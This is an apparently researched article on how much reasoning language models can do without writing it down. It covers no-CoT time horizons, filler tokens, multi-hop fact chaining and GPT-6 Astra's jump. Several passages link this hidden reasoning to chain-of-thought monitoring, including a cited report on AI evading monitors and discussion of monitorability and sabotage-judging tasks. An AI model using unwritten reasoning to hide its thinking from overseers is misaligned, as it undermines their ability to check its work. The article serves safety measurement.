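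The human time for a question is the average time people take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team timed small groups of people on others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones.

The main results use only the 32 benchmarks with short answers, so that a model has just a few forward passes to work with. The team weighted each benchmark equally and adjusted scores for lucky guesses. To estimate uncertainty, it repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time randomly sampling the benchmarks, questions and model answers and adding random errors to the human times.

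The team's three-minute estimate for GPT-5.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the true horizon could be about a third of the estimate or 20 times as long. The interval for the 373-day doubling time is 167 to 691 days. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, as METR points out for its own measurements, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

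The team also measured difficulty in a way that doesn't involve people. It had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, try each question eight times, and counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. The team dropped questions that o3-mini never answered correctly, but says this rarely excluded any that another model could answer immediately. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could replace about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning, and the figure doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The interval is narrower partly because the calculation treats the token counts as exact. Still, the doubling time is a little over a year by both measures.

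The UK AI Security Institute got a comparable result on math alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, the limit was problems that take a strong competition student about six minutes for models before GPT-6 Astra, and about 40 minutes for Astra. These figures and Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes are based on how long students take, while *Think Fast* uses the average person's time. Students probably solve math problems faster than the average person, so the close agreement between 3.5 and 3.0 is partly luck.

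Ward and colleagues also fitted the trend separately for each domain, and the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days. The models' level varies far more than their rate of progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, lists GPT-5.5's scores on individual benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 with immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
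| Grade-school word problems (GSM1k) | 84% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% |
| Competition math | 39% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% |
| Grid puzzles with a hidden rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% |
| Sudoku | 25% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% |

The experiments with deleted steps reached 51% at most on GSM8K. GPT-5.5 gets 84% without written steps on GSM1k, a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, although nobody is known to have trained it to skip the steps on such problems. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. But developers' general improvements to their models have raised scores on word problems further than those targeted experiments did.

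The puzzles with low scores mostly require trying something, seeing that it breaks a rule and trying something else. In a KenKen grid, every row, column and block of cells restricts the others. A person solves one through a long series of deductions that build on one another, and a model that must start its answer immediately has nowhere to write them down.

### Why horizons with written reasoning grow faster

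The 182-day doubling time for tasks done with written reasoning comes from METR's original study of software agents. Ward and colleagues find that this trend and their own rose at similar rates until GPT-4, in 2023, and then diverged. They attribute most of the progress since then to models reasoning in text, and less to what models can do in a single forward pass.

Greenblatt's scores for OpenAI fit this well. GPT-5.1 was only slightly better than GPT-4 at answering immediately, even though OpenAI had built its first reasoning models in between. Anthropic's and Google's scores fit less well, since their models had become much better at answering immediately.

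The difference in tasks could also explain part of METR's faster growth. A software agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, which gives it new information that a model giving one short answer doesn't get. When *Think Fast* added its own agentic tasks, still forbidding written reasoning, the doubling time became a little shorter, because the latest models do very well at them by issuing one command after another. A clean comparison would run the same models on the same tasks with and without written reasoning.

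### How solid the three-minute estimate is

Many of the benchmarks that most affect the result have no measured human times and rely on Claude's estimates. When the team used only questions with measured times, the doubling time barely changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days, or about five and a half months to five years. Errors in task lengths are also a problem for METR's horizons. In a March analysis, METR (2026) says they are the part of its modeling it is least certain about, and finds that most reasonable changes to the model would lower its recent 50% estimates.

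Critics also noticed in the fitted curves that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people under a minute or about an hour, but poorly on tasks that take around five minutes. This is because nearly all the main-set tasks longer than half an hour come from SHADE-Arena, in which the model reads a record of another AI agent's work and judges whether the agent did something harmful. A person needs a long time to read such a record, but a transformer processes all of its tokens in parallel. The hour of human time may therefore reflect a lot of reading and only a few steps of reasoning.

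The team replied that its full suite contains many more long tasks, that including them changes the trend little, and that its random errors in human times sometimes push shorter tasks above half an hour. That is reassuring about the doubling time, but the additional long tasks require longer answers or many commands, so it is less certain that models do them without any written working. The main set provides little evidence about horizons above half an hour, which is one reason for the wide range around GPT-5.5's estimate.

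Individual benchmarks can also strongly affect the result, as SHADE-Arena and a test of spotting sabotage in code both did. In a logistic fit, the tasks a model solves about half the time matter most because they determine where the curve crosses 50%. The team's random sampling already left each benchmark out of about 36% of its 10,000 calculations. In response to the criticism, the team also left out each benchmark in turn, and its conclusions about the doubling time held.

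One critic replied that SHADE-Arena appears in the suite in two closely related versions, so dropping one benchmark at a time isn't a full test. Such checks also can't rule out that the suite gives too much weight to one subject. If a third of the benchmarks tested baseball knowledge and models suddenly learned a lot about baseball, the horizon would jump, and resampling the same benchmarks would make the jump look well established.

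This matters because some of the real benchmarks test knowledge. Ward and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring recall, but argue that enough of the questions require reasoning for the result to track reasoning well, though imperfectly. They don't publish their datasets, to keep the answers out of training data. The results by domain partly support their argument. If better recall were behind most of the trend, progress should have been much slower in domains that depend little on facts, but even the slowest domain had a doubling time of 387 days.

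On programming tasks, a model may also write its reasoning into the answer, for instance in long comments or lines of code that do nothing. The team's prompts for these tasks forbade comments, explanatory text and planning inside print statements. The team can't be sure that this prevented all such reasoning, so it left these tasks out of the main results.

### What filler tokens add

In all the measurements so far, except the one with repeated problems, the model has to answer right after reading the question once. Many models do better if filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, are placed between the question and the answer. Attention can bring information from the question to the filler positions, and the model can use what it computes there when it answers.

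Early tests suggested that ordinary models couldn't use filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 from replacing a chain of thought with periods, and Pfau and colleagues then got small transformers to use filler, but only after special training.

Greenblatt found that newer models benefit without any such training, starting with Claude Opus 3. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. The gain was larger on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, where counting to 100 raised the score from 47% to 59%.

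A reader suggested that the prompt might simply have encouraged the model to try harder. To test this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 it would get filler for extra space, then left the filler out. The score was 46%, almost the same as without the promise, so the filler itself must have caused the improvement.

Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a capable model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, or 0.4 doublings, and that filler gives at most about the same gain. At the rate found in *Think Fast*, 0.4 doublings equals around five months of progress. Older models such as GPT-4 gained nothing, and too much filler often reduced the benefit. Filler lowers some models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated.

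The gain can also be larger. The team behind *Think Fast* tried filler on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the results for competition math:

| Filler | Change in Astra's score, from 77% without filler |
|---|---|
| Counting to 10 | +2.1 points |
| Counting to 50 | +6.5 points |
| Counting to 100 | +9.5 points |
| Counting to 500 | +12.4 points |
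| Counting to 1,000 | +11.6 points |

With the best amount of counting, Astra made fewer than half as many mistakes. Counting helped much less on other tests. Counting to 500 added 3.7 points on graduate-level science questions, while counting to 10 lowered the score on a test of numerical strategy questions by 14 points. Several other tests left little or no room for improvement because Astra already scored 99% or 100%.

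Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models to see what happens at the filler positions. The models answered questions that have known intermediate results, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). The table shows accuracy without filler and with the amount of filler that helped most.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
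| Adding two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

To find the intermediate results, the researchers applied the network's final output step directly to the activations at each layer and position, which shows the token those activations would make most likely. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the first number showed up most strongly in the first few filler tokens and the second number somewhat later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model was right. Both numbers still appeared in the wrong answers' activations but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them.

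The researchers then tested whether the model uses what it computes at the filler positions. They took pairs of simpler questions, each asking for one fact plus a given number, and copied the stored results at those positions from the first question into the model's run on the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in that run's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carry information about the specific question, and the model's answer partly depends on it.

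With filler, the intermediate results in the chain of equations appeared in the same order from layer to layer as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory, since filler makes the computation wider but not deeper. Yet filler still doubled both models' accuracy on problems whose steps depend on each other. The models evidently had enough layers for many of the equations they got wrong without filler, and failed for some other reason.

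Extra computation doesn't explain every gain, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler. They found improvements of up to 13 points, but the size of the effect depended on the filler, the task and the model. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the kinds of filler that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. The newer Qwen3.5-397B's score fell to nearly 0% when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

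In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication with the filler than without it. The filler positions can't have computed anything about the question, so the improvement must have another cause, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention. The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, with RL and with fine-tuning, but neither produced a lasting benefit.

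Models can also produce the filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it wrote its own in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

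## How many dependent steps models can chain without writing

Time horizons combine many kinds of task, so they don't show how many steps a model can take when each depends on the one before. Researchers measure this with multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one lookup, or hop, determines what the model looks up next.

### What a chain of facts tests

An example of a three-hop question is "What is the currency of the country where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born?" A model that can write out its steps might produce this:

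1. The architect was Jørn Utzon.
2. Utzon was born in Denmark.
3. Denmark's currency is the krone.

Leading models know all three facts. But a model can't look up Utzon's birthplace before it has identified Utzon, or the currency before it has identified Denmark. If it has to answer immediately, its layers must look up all three facts in order. So when a model gets each fact right on its own but the whole question wrong, it has failed to connect the facts.

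Combining steps in advance, as with the cup shuffles, doesn't help much here, because the network would need a stored answer for every person the first hop might return.

A correct answer is harder to interpret. Articles about the Sydney Opera House often call its designer a Danish architect, so a model might connect the building with Denmark without identifying its designer as Utzon. It might also have seen the question in its training data. Good tests therefore combine facts that rarely appear together.

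### Two hops in 2024

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both lookups inside Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first lookup, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the name Stevie Wonder became more prominent in the model's activations. In the smallest model, changes like this made the intermediate answer more prominent about 70% of the time.

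For the second hop, they strengthened the trace of Stevie Wonder in the activations and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The first hop became more reliable in larger models but the second didn't, which suggested that making models bigger might not be enough.

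*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used invented facts to rule out memorized answers. The researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions with their answers, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about the other 243 couples. The models knew the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance without writing.

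Llama 3 8B did better in other versions of the experiment. It could answer some of the questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It could also combine a made-up fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. When asked directly for the real facts, it gave them correctly about 65% of the time, so it answered roughly a third of the questions for which it could recall the real fact.

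Those answers can't have come from memory, because the people didn't exist, so Balesni and colleagues regard the 20% as clear evidence of unwritten two-hop reasoning. They couldn't explain why two made-up facts were so much harder to combine than one made-up fact and one real one.

### When the first answer comes too late

One explanation for these failures is that a transformer stores many of its facts in particular layers. Suppose a network stores the fact about Utzon's birthplace in layer 10. It can use that fact if it identifies Utzon by layer 9, but if it doesn't identify him until layer 12, it has already passed the layer it needs. A model that writes down "Utzon" avoids this problem.

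Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found evidence for this in six open models. They copied activations into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the activations represent. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this revealed the middle answer in a little under half of cases. When the model answered correctly, the middle answer first appeared around layer 9 on average and the final answer around layer 14. When the model failed despite knowing both facts, the middle answer appeared around layer 12.

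To repair the failures, they ran each question again and copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the network a second chance to use the facts stored in the layers between. Depending on the model and the position in the prompt, this produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases. However, they counted a case as repaired if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has nearly 500 combinations. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many failures late answers can explain.

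The failures with made-up facts can't be explained by models finding the first answer too late to use it in the second step. Balesni and colleagues point out that if networks stored facts in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so models should get about half the questions right. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still couldn't combine them.

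They suspect that the form of the middle answer also matters. After the first lookup, the network holds "Utzon" in the form it uses to output the name. But it learned his birthplace from text in which the name was an input, so the output form may not trigger the second lookup. If the model writes the name down, it can then read the name as an input.

Looped transformers help separate these two explanations because a second loop passes the middle answer through every layer again. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped networks trained from scratch could combine stored facts in ways that are hard for ordinary transformers, and that more loops let them follow longer chains. But *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a looped network could still fail even when it had the middle answer before the second loop began and could recall any single fact within one loop. The order of the layers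 can't explain those failures, so the form of the middle answer may be the cause.

Two other studies disagree about how orderly the process is. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a fairly clean boundary between the first hop and the second at layer 5 of the model it examined. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that later answers in a chain are often easier to read from the activations than earlier ones, even in the first layers. Some correct answers may therefore come from loose associations between the question and the answer, without a separate lookup for each hop.

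### Two and three hops in newer models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer models on facts they had learned in pretraining. The questions chain together facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death, award winners and the order in which US states joined the union. They are designed so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 97% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

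The table shows how often models got the full questions right with an immediate answer. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini results are a little less certain, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

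The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The number of hops a model can chain on one set of questions is therefore only a rough guide to how it will do on others.

Greenblatt also tested questions whose lookups don't depend on each other, such as "What is an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died?" A model can look up both numbers at the same time. In a harder version, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, so it must finish the addition before the last lookup.

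| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 86% | 89% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum of two facts | 7% | 36% |

The two versions draw on nearly the same facts, and these models can easily name an element from its atomic number, so most of the drop must come from adding one more step that depends on the others.

A small error also matters less in a sum than in a chain. When Gemini 3 Pro added six facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, though the totals were typically in the hundreds. In a chain, an intermediate answer that is off by one leads to the wrong element or the wrong year's prize winner, and every later step is then wrong.

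Models seem to need a lot of training before they can chain even two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens. The question involved three people, and the model had to follow a link to the right person and retrieve that person's birth year. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models had barely begun to do better. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that models can learn to follow such chains, but only with large amounts of training data. This could be why the skill looked almost absent in the models of 2024 and then improved quickly.

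### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a researcher wrote 24 new questions to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer, and none of the answers contained written working.

The longest chain in the published examples has six steps. It starts from a famous scientist and asks for:

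1. the city where the scientist was born
2. the longest river that flows through that city
3. the national capital farthest downstream on that river
4. the inventor whose name that capital's airport bears
5. the number of letters in the inventor's surname
6. the element with that atomic number

The researcher also tried shorter versions that already contained some of the middle answers.

| Version | Steps left | Astra | Sol |
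|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Names the city | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Names the river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Names the capital | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to find the scientist's birthplace, even though the birthplace is very well known. This suggests that each additional step lowers accuracy even when the fact is easy. The difference between 62% and 70% could be chance, since each figure comes from 50 attempts.

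Astra did better on a chain of more familiar facts. The question describes a country's flag and asks for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make that country's national drink. This takes about five steps. Astra was right every time, while Sol was right in 5% of attempts. On a shorter version that names the drink, Astra was again right every time and Sol was never right.

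The researcher estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Both models failed every attempt to decode a short message from one example of the code.

The test was informal, and the researcher describes it as less systematic than the work on time horizons. It compared only two models, the examples above are ones the researcher found especially instructive, and the chart labels may be off by one hop. Running one question 20 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but gives little evidence about similar questions. Astra may have skipped steps in some chains, though the researcher thinks this is unlikely for most of them. Contamination is also unlikely, because the researcher made up many of the questions. Still, the difference between the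 two models is too large and consistent to be an accident.

### When the facts are in the prompt

Models can follow much longer chains if the prompt contains the facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall the facts, they got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt listed the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, they got at least 94% right at up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two scored at chance.

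A third version listed real facts under their real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. They scored 36% to 71% at six hops. Already knowing the facts evidently helps a model follow a chain that it could not follow from the prompt alone.

Greenblatt got similar results by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a complete table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model got every two- and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes 1,000 questions that require chains of up to ten lookups. Astra got all of them right, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%.

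The layer-order explanation suggests why facts in the prompt are easier to chain. A fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers, but attention can retrieve a line of the prompt in many layers. A network can also join lines in pairs, as it can with the cup shuffles, before finding the start of the chain, so ten hops would take only four rounds. Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it can do ten dependent lookups in sequence.

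Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, though. *ImplicitHop* also tested the same models on invented networks of linked points. They could name a neighbor of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that a point can have several neighbors, so the model may have to track several routes at once, whereas each hop in a question about the architect's birth country has one right answer.

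### Half an hour of math and two minutes of trivia

The researcher who tested Astra estimates that someone who knows the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the chains that Astra fails. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates Astra's time horizon on competition math without written reasoning at about 24 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 41 minutes.

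The two results are compatible because human time measures all the work a person does, including work that a network can do in parallel or skip. Suppose a student working on a contest problem spends 20 minutes on approaches that fail, five on arithmetic and five on checking. A model that recognizes the type of problem can skip the failed approaches and the checking, and it can do much of the arithmetic in parallel. That may leave only a few steps that have to happen one after another. A six-hop question takes a person only a few seconds per fact, but each hop after the first needs the previous answer.

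The same team's separate estimates for other tests also vary widely. Astra's horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen puzzles and 2.6 hours on judging records of other agents' work, so no single length of time separates the tasks Astra can do without writing from those it can't.

Models can also rank differently on competition math and on chains of facts. Opus 4.5 solves more competition problems immediately than Opus 4, but Greenblatt found it does worse on chains of facts. Gemini 3 Pro is only two points ahead of Opus 4.5 on the math problems, but it was five times as likely to name the right element from a sum. So a longer time horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can chain more steps.

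Counting the reasoning tokens another model needs has a similar weakness. A thousand tokens could describe a hundred independent calculations or one long chain, and only the chain requires great depth. Counting hops comes closer to measuring what limits a network, but the count depends on how familiar the facts are and whether they are in the prompt.

These differences help predict which tasks will stop needing written reasoning. A model reviewing a contract might have to follow a clause to a definition and the definition to a schedule, all in the prompt. It may soon be able to do this without writing, if it can't already. It will probably need written steps for longer when a question connects four obscure facts from unrelated parts of its training data, even though that question might take a person no more time than the contract task.

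## Why GPT-6 Astra needed less written reasoning than the trend predicted

Ward and colleagues fitted their trend to models from 2019 to April 2026, ending with GPT-5.5, which had a no-CoT time horizon of three minutes. Horizons doubled every 373 days on that trend, so the leading model in early September 2026 should have had a horizon of just under four minutes. Their median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same team estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

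### About three doublings at once

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. On competition math without written reasoning, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That 8.6-fold increase, or 3.1 doublings, would have taken a little over three years on the earlier trend.

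AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate and that it had limited time for testing. Its December figures, which 凤凰网科技 reported, are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six minutes for any model it had tested earlier. This ratio is 6.7, or 2.7 doublings, a little smaller than the ratio to OpenAI's previous model. It is probably the better guide to how far Astra departed from the trend, because it compares Astra with the best earlier model.

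OpenAI had been somewhat behind Anthropic and Google at solving problems without written reasoning. Their best models of 2025 solved just under half of Greenblatt's competition problems when answering immediately. In 2026, GPT-5.5 solved only 39% of nearly the same problems, with a somewhat different prompt. Astra solved 77%, far more than the other companies' 2025 models.

### A test suite with too few hard tasks

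Ward and colleagues ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks from *Think Fast*. Users can't switch Astra's reasoning off completely, so they set it to low effort and used a system prompt meant to make it answer from recall. In their tests with filler, OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any of about 71,000 answers.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. This leaves few tasks near the 50% point, which makes the horizon hard to estimate. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve crosses 80% at one minute and 50% at 2.5 hours, so each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by only about 17%. The 2.5-hour estimate is unreliable because the curve is so flat. When the team resampled the benchmarks, the median estimate was 7.2 hours, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks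 in the suite.

To get a more useful estimate, the team added ten invented benchmarks with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Every benchmark has equal weight, so the invented ones made up about a quarter of the data. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of about 8 minutes to an hour.

The team also calculated an estimate without the benchmarks Astra had mastered and got 9.2 minutes. That is probably too low, since it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

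The result depends heavily on how many benchmarks the team invents and how long their tasks are. The table shows the median estimates for some of the combinations the team tried.

| Invented benchmarks | Shortest tasks take 2 hours | Shortest tasks take 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |

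One critic objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros. The curve fitted to the real benchmarks doesn't predict them. The plotted success rates suggest that Astra might well solve about half of any new tasks that take people two to four hours. The critic preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall with task length the way the curve requires. If it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes.

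A member of the team replied that the fitted curve isn't informative either when a model solves nearly every task. Astra does badly on some tasks that take people only minutes, such as sudoku and KenKen, so the team member thought it reasonable to assume that longer tasks of this kind exist and that Astra would fail them. They conceded that the method is "not super principled" and that the suite needs longer tasks.

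The critic is right that the upper end of the range comes mostly from the team's assumptions. Astra would probably not solve half of all tasks that take people several hours. Nearly all the tasks in the main set that take longer than half an hour are the SHADE-Arena records, which a network can read in parallel, so success on them is weak evidence that Astra could do several hours of math or programming. The eight-minute lower end is more reliable, and even that is about twice what the trend predicted.

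### Large gains on grid puzzles, small ones on sudoku

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The gains on individual tests vary a great deal:

| Benchmark, with immediate answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles with a hidden rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
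| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Keeping track of what characters believe (Sally-Anne) | 59% | 99% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Logic puzzles (Puzzle Baron) | 3% | 35% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Judging another agent from its actions alone | 56% | 54% |

The team takes these results to mean that Astra is much better at tasks that need serial reasoning. That fits most of the table, but Astra hardly improved on sudoku, which is as serial as any of these tasks. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People can spend minutes looking for the rule and then apply it quickly. A hard sudoku has no such rule to find, and nearly all the time goes into deductions that depend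 on earlier ones. Astra may have gained most on tasks where a network can recognize what a person has to search for, as the chess networks do.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are less dramatic than the overall one. Only 16 benchmarks gave a usable horizon for Astra, with a median of two to three minutes. These benchmarks exclude the tests Astra has mastered, but they show that many short tasks are still too hard for it without written steps.

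### Had Astra seen the answers before?

Contamination would make a model look better at immediate answers without any change in how it reasons. It would raise scores on older public tests but not on new questions. It would also weaken the connection between how hard a question is and whether the model answers it correctly.

Astra doesn't fit this pattern well. It was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the chains of facts in the previous section, many of which their author had made up. On the competition problems in the *Think Fast* suite, it succeeded less often on longer problems, which allowed the team to estimate a math horizon of 24 minutes. Counting to 500 before answering also raised its score on those problems from 77% to about 90%. A model that remembers an answer shouldn't need that much extra computation to give it, so Astra is probably working out at least some of the answers.

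Contamination could still have had a smaller effect on AISI's measurement, since contest problems and their solutions are widely available online. But if it had doubled Astra's measured horizon and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged, Astra's true horizon would be about 15 minutes, still two doublings above Sol's. So contamination may explain some of the jump on math, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

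### Better pretraining

OpenAI changed several things at once. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." Nobody outside the company can compare versions of Astra that differ in just one of these.

Pachocki attributes the improvement in unwritten reasoning to pretraining. In the September 2026 essay, he lists this improvement as one of three reasons OpenAI can rely less on reading the chain of thought. The other two are that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people, and that they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Neither of those would raise a model's score on a test where it writes no steps.

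If pretraining is responsible, the improvement should be broad, because next-token prediction covers every subject. It should also be present in the pretrained model, before any RL. The first prediction holds up fairly well. Only OpenAI can check the second, because it hasn't released the pretrained model.

Two OpenAI studies come closer to separating the stages of training. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) examined how the size of the pretrained model and the length of its reasoning affect how much a second model can learn from its chain of thought. It found that longer chains are usually more informative. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons little, so a company that upgrades its pretraining can get the same answers with less written reasoning.

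This gives developers a financial reason to prefer the larger model. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the smaller model with the longer chain is easier to oversee but needs more computation, which is expensive for companies that handle millions of requests. But Guan and colleagues measured what a reader can learn from the text, and a chain of thought can be short and uninformative even when the model could have written more. Their results don't show how well either model would perform without written reasoning.

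*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) addresses that question directly. Инк reports that it covers the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study found that lower perplexity was closely linked to better reasoning without CoT. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because perplexity depends mainly on pretraining, while test scores also reflect everything after pretraining.

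The link with perplexity is still a correlation. Perplexity falls when a developer adds data or parameters, and a larger network usually has more layers. Some architectural changes also helped, so pretraining isn't the only influence.

Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest how pretraining could have this effect. In them, pretrained small models learned much faster to follow long chains of rules in one pass. Better pretraining could have given Astra more stored procedures and made them easier to combine. It would help less with sudoku, where a model that knows the procedure still has to carry it out.

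Better pretraining explains the departure from the trend only if pretraining improved unusually quickly, because steady improvement would have produced a steady trend. The history of OpenAI's models makes this believable. Their immediate answers barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, so most of the company's progress in that period may have come from written reasoning. A later return to pretraining could then have produced several years' worth of improvement at once.

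Astra's general capability rose much less sharply. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In mathematics alone, Astra set a record of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

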